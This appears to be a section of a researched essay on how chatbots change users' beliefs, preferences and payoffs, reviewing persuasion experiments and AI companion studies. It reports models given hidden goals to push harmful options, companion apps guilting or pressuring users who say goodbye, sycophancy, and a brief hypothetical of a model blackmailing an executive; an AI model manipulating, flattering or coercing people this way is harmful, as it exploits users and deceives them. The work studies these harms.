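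The researchers then sent the fine to the experimenter instead of the partner. This made the people who cared about others more likely to keep the agreement. They could no longer see the fine as compensation that bought them permission to break the agreement, so they had to see it as a punishment. An incentive's effect therefore depends on what people take it to mean as well as what it costs them.

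*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) surveys fifty experiments and finds that incentives commonly affect social motives, weakening them more often than strengthening them. It also concludes that well-designed fines and subsidies can minimize this crowding out or even reverse it. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

This evidence shows that changing a person's payoffs can also change their preferences, but not that the two are the same thing. Crowding out means that an incentive directly affects the cost of an action and indirectly affects the motive for it. The day-care result is surprising only because these effects pull in opposite directions. The problem is with the definition of payoff manipulation. It requires preferences to stay the same, so an unjust fine that also weakened people's sense of duty would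 not be pure payoff manipulation. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, incentives can also affect motives by changing how people learn new preferences, so a penalty could in principle change only payoffs at first and later change preferences too.

### Wanting only what is within reach

Restricting someone's options can also change their wants. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that adjust to what a person can get. The fox neither chooses nor notices the change in his wants, which spares him the frustration of wanting what he can't have.

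The same could happen to Ana. Suppose the streak penalty of 3 keeps her at home for a year and, to avoid missing her friends, she gradually comes to value an evening with them at 3.5 instead of 6. When the penalty first kept her in, she lost 2 by her values at the time. By her new values, staying in is 0.5 better than going out even without the penalty. The app's maker could now remove the penalty, see her stay at home anyway, and truthfully report that she was happy there. After enough years without boats, workers on Zimmerman's island might likewise say that they never much wanted to leave.

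A want that follows a loss of options isn't always suspect. Elster contrasts adaptation with deliberate character planning. A runner who ruins her knee may take up swimming and set out to love it. Her injury led to the new want, but she chose the change and knows why she made it. Elster observes that adaptation tends to make people think less of what they can't have, whereas planning tends to make them think more of what they can. The runner can come to love swimming without telling herself that running was never much fun. This difference is only a rough guide, because someone getting over a break-up may deliberately dwell on an ex-partner's worst habits.

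The idea of adaptive preferences depends on a distinction between options and wants, even though such preferences are sometimes treated as a reason to distrust any sharp line between the two. Describing the fox's case requires that distinction, because a change in what he could reach caused a change in what he wanted. The fable does give reason to doubt that victims of payoff manipulation will always be able to complain, since a penalty that lasts long enough may remove both the want and the complaint.

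### When beliefs, wants and surroundings run together

Taken literally, the fable describes a fox who changes his belief about the grapes and may want sweet ones as much as ever. If he has stopped wanting grapes altogether, his preference has changed, but he walks away from the vine in either case.

Modeling an AI system's influence with a causal influence diagram requires separate nodes for beliefs and preferences, but Carroll and colleagues warn that the system may represent the world in categories that don't match human ones. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence someone's mind, even if that is the result. Translating its categories into human ones could be too hard to compute, or even impossible.

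The boundary between a person and her surroundings can be just as unclear. Suppose the value Ana places on an evening with the chatbot has risen from 4 to 5. The option itself may have improved, because the chatbot has built up a detailed memory of her life and become better company, or Ana may have changed by growing fond of it. Erasing the chatbot's memory might help show which happened, but if part of her fondness is for being remembered, the two explanations overlap.

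Search engines are a case outside the model. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine has a kind of coercive power over people who rely on it, because it can hide results and so control their options. Hiding results could also affect people's beliefs and eventually their preferences. Someone who never sees a result may believe that it doesn't exist, and after years of seeing the same few sources may lose any taste for others.

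These difficulties make some cases impossible to classify, but affect others less. For example, a higher taxi fare doesn't change how much Ana likes her friends, and a lie about her friends can influence her choice without changing what she wants from an evening.

### One act, several causes

Because an act in these cases can be both preference manipulation and payoff manipulation, it is more useful to ask which causes contributed to a choice, and how much, than to assign the act to one category.

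Suppose months of use have moved Ana's values only slightly, to 5 for friends and 4.5 for the chatbot, and that breaking her streak lowers her payoff by only 1.

| What changed | Going out | Staying in | Ana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 5 | 4.5 | Goes out |
| Streak only | 6 − 1 = 5 | 4 | Goes out |
| Both | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4.5 | Stays in |

Neither the change in her preferences nor the change in her payoffs would have kept her at home by itself, so it makes no sense to ask which one did. By her original values, the shift in her preferences alone would have left her no worse off and the streak alone would have left her worse off by 1, but together they left her worse off by 2. She would go out again if either change were undone.

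With larger changes, either one alone is enough to keep her in. If the penalty for breaking the streak is 3 and her values have moved to 3 and 5, removing only the streak would not change her evenings, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the streak had never mattered.

Separating the causes also helps settle what Ana can complain about. In the table's last row, she stays in for an evening worth 4.5 by her new values, when without the streak she would have had one worth 5. Even if only her new values count, the streak has made her worse off by 0.5. Whether the shift in her values also harmed her is a harder question, but the app's maker can't use that difficulty to dismiss the complaint about the streak.

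## What persuasion experiments with AI measure

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. The researchers compare their answers with those of a control group. The comparison shows how much the conversation shifted people's answers, but not whether it changed their beliefs, their preferences or both.

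Suppose Ana's support for a congestion charge is the product of two numbers from 0 to 10: how much she thinks the charge would clean the air, and how much she cares about clean air. At first these are 5 and 8, so her support is 40 out of 100. After a conversation with a chatbot, her support is 50. She may now expect more from the charge (6.25 × 8 = 50), or she may care more about clean air (5 × 10 = 50). Researchers who measure only her support see the same 10-point rise in both cases.

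Researchers could distinguish a change in Ana's values from a change in her beliefs by also asking her about a ban on wood stoves. If she has come to care more about clean air, her support for the ban should rise too, but a new belief about congestion charges shouldn't affect it. In experiments on AI persuasion, researchers mostly ask only about the issue under discussion. They measure an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of something, which combines beliefs and values.

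Some experiments record a choice instead, such as signing a petition or giving money. People have less reason to fake a choice when they have to give something up to make it. But choices also depend on effort and payoffs, so they are no easier to trace to a single cause.

### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation specifically rather than persuasion in general. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, one study for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

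About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The rest read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model.

Participants gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the model tried to persuade them. Someone who started on the opposite side from the model's goal counted as having "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the goal counted as having a "strengthened" belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. Participants then had two chances to act on their final position.

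| Domain | What participants rated | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy | Signing a petition | Giving up part of a bonus to a campaigning non-profit |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Asking to see a financial adviser | Investing a bonus in the split they had chosen |
| Health | Which of two supplements they preferred | Asking to see a health adviser | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

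The researchers had invented the non-profits, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only at the end, so the bonuses seemed to be at stake.

The results are odds ratios, which compare each AI condition with the cards. In finance, for example, 327 people flipped and 175 didn't after talking to the model with manipulative instructions, which gives odds of 1.87. After reading the cards, 153 flipped and 282 didn't, which gives odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 ÷ 0.54, or about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the model with manipulative instructions and the second is for the model without them. A dagger marks results that are statistically compatible with no difference.

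| Domain | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 / 1.39 | 2.10 / 1.83 | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.25† / 1.25† |
| Finance | 4.76 / 3.53 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.52 / 1.38 |
| Health | 1.04† / 0.73 | 1.42 / 0.79† | 1.07† / 1.05† | 1.16† / 1.02† |

The largest effects were in finance, and they are probably changes in belief. Participants were all asked to choose the split that would earn the most over five years, so they had the same goal, and anyone who moved money to the risky fund had most likely come to expect more from it. Participants who invested their bonus were acting on that expectation.

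The health studies come closer to measuring preferences. One sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other took at least an hour and had few side effects. A participant who switched to the fast tablet may have started to care less about grogginess, or she may have stopped expecting to feel groggy. Akbulut and colleagues count both changes as "belief change", which they define to include changes in preference.

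Health was also the model's worst subject. Without manipulative instructions, it strengthened fewer people's views on health than the cards did. This may be due as much to the cards as to the model, because the health cards looked like reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

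Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country does not reliably predict results in another.

### Manipulative tactics and successful influence

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can harm people. Process harm comes from trying to bypass someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them.

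The researchers use propensity as a proxy for process harm and efficacy as a proxy for outcome harm. Propensity is how often the model uses any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Efficacy is how often participants change their views or act in the way the model promotes.

Another language model checked every response from the public policy studies for manipulative cues. It found them in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' views or got them to act.

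Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting. The count of these cues is also uncertain, because the judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set of responses.

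A developer therefore can't infer from a low count of manipulative cues that a model has little influence. High efficacy doesn't prove manipulation, because participants persuaded by a good argument also count as successes, which is why the researchers call the measure "persuasive efficacy." It doesn't prove outcome harm either, because the study didn't establish that anyone's new position was worse for them.

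The study covers almost no payoff manipulation, because its definition of manipulation excludes coercion and the chatbot could not reward or penalize anyone. False promises are the closest case, but they are belief manipulation because they change what a person expects to gain without changing what she will gain. A model that avoided all eight cues could still blackmail an executive if it had access to his email.

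### Whether persuasion with facts changes preferences

The largest body of evidence on what makes chatbots persuasive comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information the models were given about the participant.

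Facts mattered most. Models told to offer facts and evidence raised agreement by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which engage more directly with people's values and experiences, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

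The models often got facts wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. But falsehood doesn't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it became no more persuasive.

A later set of experiments supports the same explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders who could win cash prizes. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them narrowed but did not close the gap.

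The coached debaters wrote about 54 words a message and took a minute and a half over each, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models were no longer more persuasive. The models' checkable claims fell from about 37 a conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how much they felt understood or enjoyed the conversation.

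This persuasion seems to work mainly through beliefs. In Ana's case, listing studies of congestion charges is a way to raise the 5, and her support can reach 50 without any change in how much she cares about clean air. The chatbot has manipulated her beliefs if its claims are false or misleadingly selected, but it may have done nothing wrong if they are true and fair.

This is uncertain for two reasons. First, people may take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case without coming to believe any particular claim, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not rule out. Second, facts can change what a person thinks about. If Ana had been thinking mostly about the cost of driving and the chatbot talks only about asthma, clean air may count for more in her answer that afternoon. It seems premature to call this a change in preference unless it lasts or affects her other choices. Measuring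 beliefs and values separately would help, but the main outcome in both sets of experiments was agreement with a policy.

### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act on it seem to be different tasks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Participants who agreed had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate website. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

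The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the true correlation could still be moderate. The results for particular strategies are more informative. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that could combine all the others.

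Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures rose mostly among those who already did. A supporter can sign after a chat without changing their beliefs or preferences. One of the more effective strategies was to encourage people to plan how they would act, which might help them do something they already wanted to do. Researchers who recorded only the signatures might conclude that the chatbot had changed what these people wanted.

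The last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked to one of them or to Claude Opus 4.6 and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the model by 21.3p. The money was real and the model's lead of 14.7p was large, though most people would give up 20p more readily than they would change their values.

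A donation can be evidence of a preference, because the donor gives up money she could have kept, but it also depends on what she believes the money will achieve, which the model had instructions to explain. In an invented example, a participant would give 40p to provide a child with a week of clean water, but at first thinks the money would mostly pay for office costs. She donates after the model persuades her that it would provide the water. She cares about the child as much as before, and her payoffs from keeping the money are the same.

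### Sponsored books and harmful advice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested advertising in chatbots by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the rest.

| How participants found a book | Share who chose a sponsored one |
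|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect on how often people chose them, but actively promoting them nearly tripled that rate. Telling people about the promotion made no statistically significant difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that disclosure is enough to protect them.

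After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% of participants kept the book, with no significant difference between any of the groups. If the chatbot had merely worn people down, those in the promotion groups should have been more likely to take the dollar, so Salvi and colleagues take this result as evidence that the chatbot had created real interest in the books.

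The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had seen active promotion and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it after the disclosure.

This comes closer to measuring preference than an agreement score does, and it holds payoffs constant, since every book was free and every swap was worth a dollar. It still doesn't separate wanting a book from believing that it is good. Nobody had read the book yet, and readers who learned that it was sponsored still couldn't tell whether the chatbot had described it accurately. The swap also misses changes in how much a reader values a book unless they change her decision. If a thriller was worth $3 to her and promotion raised that to $4, or lowered it to $2, she would keep it in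 either case.

Asking people to rate all their options gives more detail. In Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 233 participants rated four options on a 10-point scale before and after talking to an assistant built on GPT-4o. One option was best for the situation described and the other three were harmful. Some participants bought products, such as a fitness tracker, while others dealt with emotional problems, such as criticism at work. The assistant was either neutral, secretly promoting one of the harmful options, or secretly promoting one using a list of psychological tactics.

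| Share of cases that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for two of the financial results, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the hidden goal.) Explicit tactics added little to the effect of a hidden goal, as in the Google DeepMind study on public policy.

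Participants rated every option, so Sabour and colleagues could see that the promoted option had gained and the best one had lost. These ratings come closer than a single score to measuring how people rank their options, but they don't measure the values behind the ranking. Participants played an imaginary user whose budget and needs the researchers had fixed in advance. Someone who ended up recommending an expensive tracker to a user on a tight budget had therefore probably misjudged what would serve that user.

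Shifts in the emotional decisions could more easily reflect a change in values. A participant who comes to favour blaming herself for criticism at work may have changed her view of how she ought to respond, or may only now think that self-blame works. She was also rating her response to an event that hadn't happened to her, and the assistants knew participants' personality traits, which a real chatbot might have to guess.

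### How long the effects last

A change in values should usually outlast the conversation that caused it, so follow-up surveys give some indication of how deep an effect went. Neither Sabour and colleagues nor Google DeepMind's researchers conducted one.

In the 2025 political study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained, a substantial share for a conversation of about nine minutes.

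The effects were much smaller in the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people who had discussed political issues five to ten months earlier in the contest with expert persuaders. The effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment got a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The researchers had registered the original experiments in advance, but not the follow-up. The two political studies also used different models and issues, so their results don't form a single curve.

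The remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, but they needn't reflect new values. A participant might remember one striking statistic about rent controls and still want the same things from housing policy. The decline is equally hard to interpret, because a new belief and a new preference could both fade. People forget facts, and they also return to their usual concerns after a conversation.

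The evidence is therefore strong that a short conversation can change what people say they believe and what they choose soon afterwards, at least among paid participants in online studies. It gives little support to the claim that one conversation changes people's values permanently. Whether many conversations could do so is a separate question. If each caused a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the effects added up, ten would shift someone by 19 points, but later conversations might equally repeat what the person had already heard and add nothing. People who talk to a companion app every night have repeated conversations as a matter of course, and Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversation as a subject for future research.

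## What AI companions do to users' wants and to the cost of leaving

Apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer artificial friends, partners and mentors, but many people use ordinary chatbots for the same purpose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. In their answers, general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT (68%) were far more common than dedicated companion apps (5%). Whether such a system changes what people want, what they believe or what they would lose by leaving depends on its features.

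### How each feature works

Memory mainly affects payoffs. A chatbot that stores details of Ana's job and family is better company than one that starts afresh every night. The improvement is real, but she would lose it by switching to a rival app, which would have none of those details. An operator can reduce this loss by letting users take their records with them. Kirk and colleagues also ran a trial in which half the participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Those participants noticed the memory, but it had little effect on how much they liked the chatbot or how attached they became. Four weeks of short conversations may not create a history that users would mind losing.

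Flattery affects beliefs first. If Ana describes a quarrel with a friend and the chatbot tells her she was right, she may believe it. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic systems made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve conflicts. Ana could therefore see less of her friend while valuing friendship as much as ever. But praise is also pleasant, so if Ana gets it every time she uses the chatbot, she can form a habit of using it and, in time, a preference for it. The paper also cites an analysis of chats with users who had come to harm, in which chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of messages. Those users were a selected group, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary chats or prove that flattery caused the harm.

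Simulated affection changes Ana's beliefs if she takes it literally and thinks somebody is waiting for her. It can also change her preferences without deceiving her. People grow fond of characters in novels while knowing they are invented, and Ana could grow fond of a chatbot in the same way. A notice that the chatbot is an AI would correct the false belief but might not reduce her fondness.

Streaks and paywalls change payoffs, because a user who skips a night loses the streak and a user who reaches the paywall must pay to continue. A price shown at the start is like any other price, but one that appears after months of free conversation is harder to judge, because by then the user may want the chatbot more than they did at first. A streak can also change preferences indirectly, since it brings the user back every night and people often come to like what they do regularly.

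Farewell messages can work on beliefs or payoffs, depending on what they say.

### Messages that delay a goodbye

Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave. In three sets of chatbot records, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye, and the share was over half among some of the longest ones. A goodbye gives the app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

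The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers read the replies, agreed on six categories of manipulation and coded every reply. The team analysed only the replies on which both coders agreed.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average of the first five, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Only the apps' side of the conversations was real, although the paper calls them "real farewells". On three of the apps the researchers also picked popular characters, so some of the manipulative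 replies may come from the way people wrote those characters. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the companies intended any of the manipulation.

In an experiment to measure the effect on people, 1,161 US adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The chatbot answered either neutrally or with one of five manipulative replies taken from AI companion apps. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

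| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.2 | Nothing |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 15.5% | 98 | 3.6 | Beliefs about what staying will bring |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 | 1.6 | Payoffs, by making the exit unpleasant |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.5 | Payoffs, by making the exit rude |
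| Complains that the user is leaving already | 34.2% | 43 | 1.0 | Payoffs, by making the exit awkward |
| Says it exists only for the user | 21.1% | 42 | 0.9 | Payoffs, by adding guilt |

(The sixth category, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, made up 3.2% of manipulative replies, and the experiment left it out. It resembles sludge, because the user has to say goodbye twice.)

The last column classifies each row by this section's distinction. Suppose logging off to sleep is worth 3 to Ana and ten more minutes of chat are worth 2. If a plea not to leave would make her feel bad enough to lower the value of logging off from 3 to 1.5, she stays. If the chatbot instead hints at a secret, she may expect staying to be worth 4. The hint is belief manipulation if there is no secret worth hearing, and an inducement if there is. Neither the plea nor the hint changes what she wants from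 her evening.

The guilt appeal is also partly belief manipulation, because Ana is more likely to feel guilty if she half believes the chatbot would suffer. The pretend grab imitates coercion but doesn't remove any options, because the button that ends the conversation still works.

Participants' reports fit this classification only partly. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, as expected. But guilt didn't explain any of the effects, and anger helped explain the extra messages after every manipulative reply, as some people stayed to answer back. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the user was polite about it. The main cost of leaving a chatbot they had just met seems to have been being rude. Guilt usually needs a closer relationship, so pleas may have more effect on someone who has used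 a companion for months, but the experiment couldn't test that.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but people who got the hint did not expect to enjoy staying any more than people who got a neutral reply. In the first experiment, the hint kept people for less than two minutes on average, and such brief curiosity is not a lasting change in what they want.

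Users may leave apps that use the cruder tactics. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral reply, 70 for the claim to exist only for the user and 74 for the pretend grab. For the hint it was 43, no higher than for the neutral reply. So the tactic that kept people longest didn't make them more likely to say they would leave, and competition between apps is unlikely to remove it.

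### Wanting something without enjoying it more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction a person can want something more and more while liking it less.

This distinction helps with the problem of the two scales. Ana's choices measure how much she wants something, which can differ from how much she enjoys it. After months of use, her choices imply that an evening with the chatbot is worth 5 to her and one with her friends 3, so staying in looks like a gain of 2. But suppose she would still enjoy her friends as much as ever, and enjoys the chatbot no more than she did at the start. Then the new numbers reflect only a stronger desire for the chatbot, and she gets no benefit to offset the loss of 2 by her old values. The piano pupil is different, because she both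 wants to play more and enjoys it more.

Wanting a companion more without enjoying it more is therefore evidence of a harmful change in preferences, but it isn't proof. People have good reasons to want things they don't enjoy, such as sitting with a sick parent. In a long marriage, excitement often fades while attachment grows, and people don't usually call that dependence if the couple support each other. Anyone making the case for harm has to check whether the person gained something other than pleasure. Enjoyment doesn't rule out harm either, since a companion could leave someone worse off even if she enjoyed using it.

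### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to look for a gap between wanting and liking. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B using a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The versions ranged in warmth from one that was formal and distant to one whose replies included jokes, personal confidences and claims to feelings and experiences of its own.

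The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version of the chatbot, with or without memory, and to personal or political topics. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones on 100-point scales.

| What participants rated | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|
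| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Participants' sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions. They also felt less understood as the weeks passed, which counts against the comparison with a maturing marriage. The warmer versions lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health over the month.

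For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers call a dependency profile. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, and one for every 11 given a warmer chatbot and personal topics instead of a colder one and political topics.

Because participants were randomly assigned to different versions, this is strong evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people more attached to it. It is weaker evidence of a harmful change in preferences. "Wanting" was measured mainly by one question about sadness, and the answers rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People might answer the same way about an evening class they had merely enjoyed. The profiles depend only on whether each measure rose or fell, so someone whose liking fell very slightly could count as dependent.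 Participants also still found the warmer versions more engaging at the end.

In a behavioural test at the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Moderately warm versions got the most goodbyes, but the coldest also got many, so the warmer and colder groups didn't differ overall.

The result on future companionship comes closest to a change in what people want. The warmth of the sessions affected people's interest in AI companions after four weeks, but it had no detectable effect a month later in a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session. This suggests that repeated conversations can change that interest when a single one doesn't, though Kirk and colleagues measured people's intentions on the last day, not what they did months later.

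Attachment and appeal peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already closer to that peak than to the extremes. Warmth is most appealing at first, so developers who collect ratings after a single conversation would overestimate how much people will like a warm model later.

Four weeks with a warmer version also raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by 4.9 points, though most still doubted it. Someone who thinks a chatbot may have feelings has more reason to feel guilty about leaving it, so this shift in belief can make it harder to leave later. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% across a somewhat wider range than the trial used. Some of the effects of "warmth" may therefore be due to sycophancy.

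### Who becomes lonelier, and who was lonely already

Companions seem to help some people, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better wellbeing than those without it. In a third, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a companion, though the people had met briefly first, which may have helped. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell more among participants who sent more messages over a week, though this result was exploratory.

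Longer trials have mostly found no average effect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether participants discussed personal matters. None of this had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found no significant effect on social health in a 21-day trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships.

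Fang and colleagues found that heavier chatbot use went with more loneliness. This doesn't establish that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Suppose lonely people start at 60 on a loneliness scale and chat for two hours a day, while others start at 30 and chat for ten minutes. If the chatbot lowers the first group's score by 5 and doesn't change the second's, heavy users finish at 55 and light users at 30, so heavy users are still lonelier even though the chatbot reduced their loneliness.

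Comparing each person's change would solve the problem in that example, but not in every case. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and use the chatbot more, and researchers would then blame the chatbot for loneliness that the break-up caused.

The same difficulty affects the longest study, *Living with AI Companions*, in which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The most intensive users at the start were using the app more for companionship a year later, as would be expected if use had strengthened the want. People who were more engaged at the second survey also spent less time with others in person and had slightly lower wellbeing. The researchers accounted for initial wellbeing, but they measured contact with others and later wellbeing at the same time. A user who turned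 to the app after their best friend moved away would also fit this pattern. The links were small, and about a quarter of those who replied to the second survey had stopped using the app.

Heavy use may be harmful even if heavy users already differed from other users before they started. According to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and deepen loneliness, particularly among people who already had little support. These people are also the most likely to become heavy users, and an average over everyone could hide the effects on them. A trial that randomly assigned some existing heavy users to cut down would be more informative than another comparison of voices.

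Even a clear effect on loneliness wouldn't show whether a chatbot had changed people's wants, their beliefs or the cost of leaving it.

### Losing a companion

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users protested under the hashtag #keep4o and described the old model as a companion and a substitute therapist. OpenAI restored it for paying users, then retired it in February 2026. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) called the August change traumatic "cause I lost my digital friend". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning."

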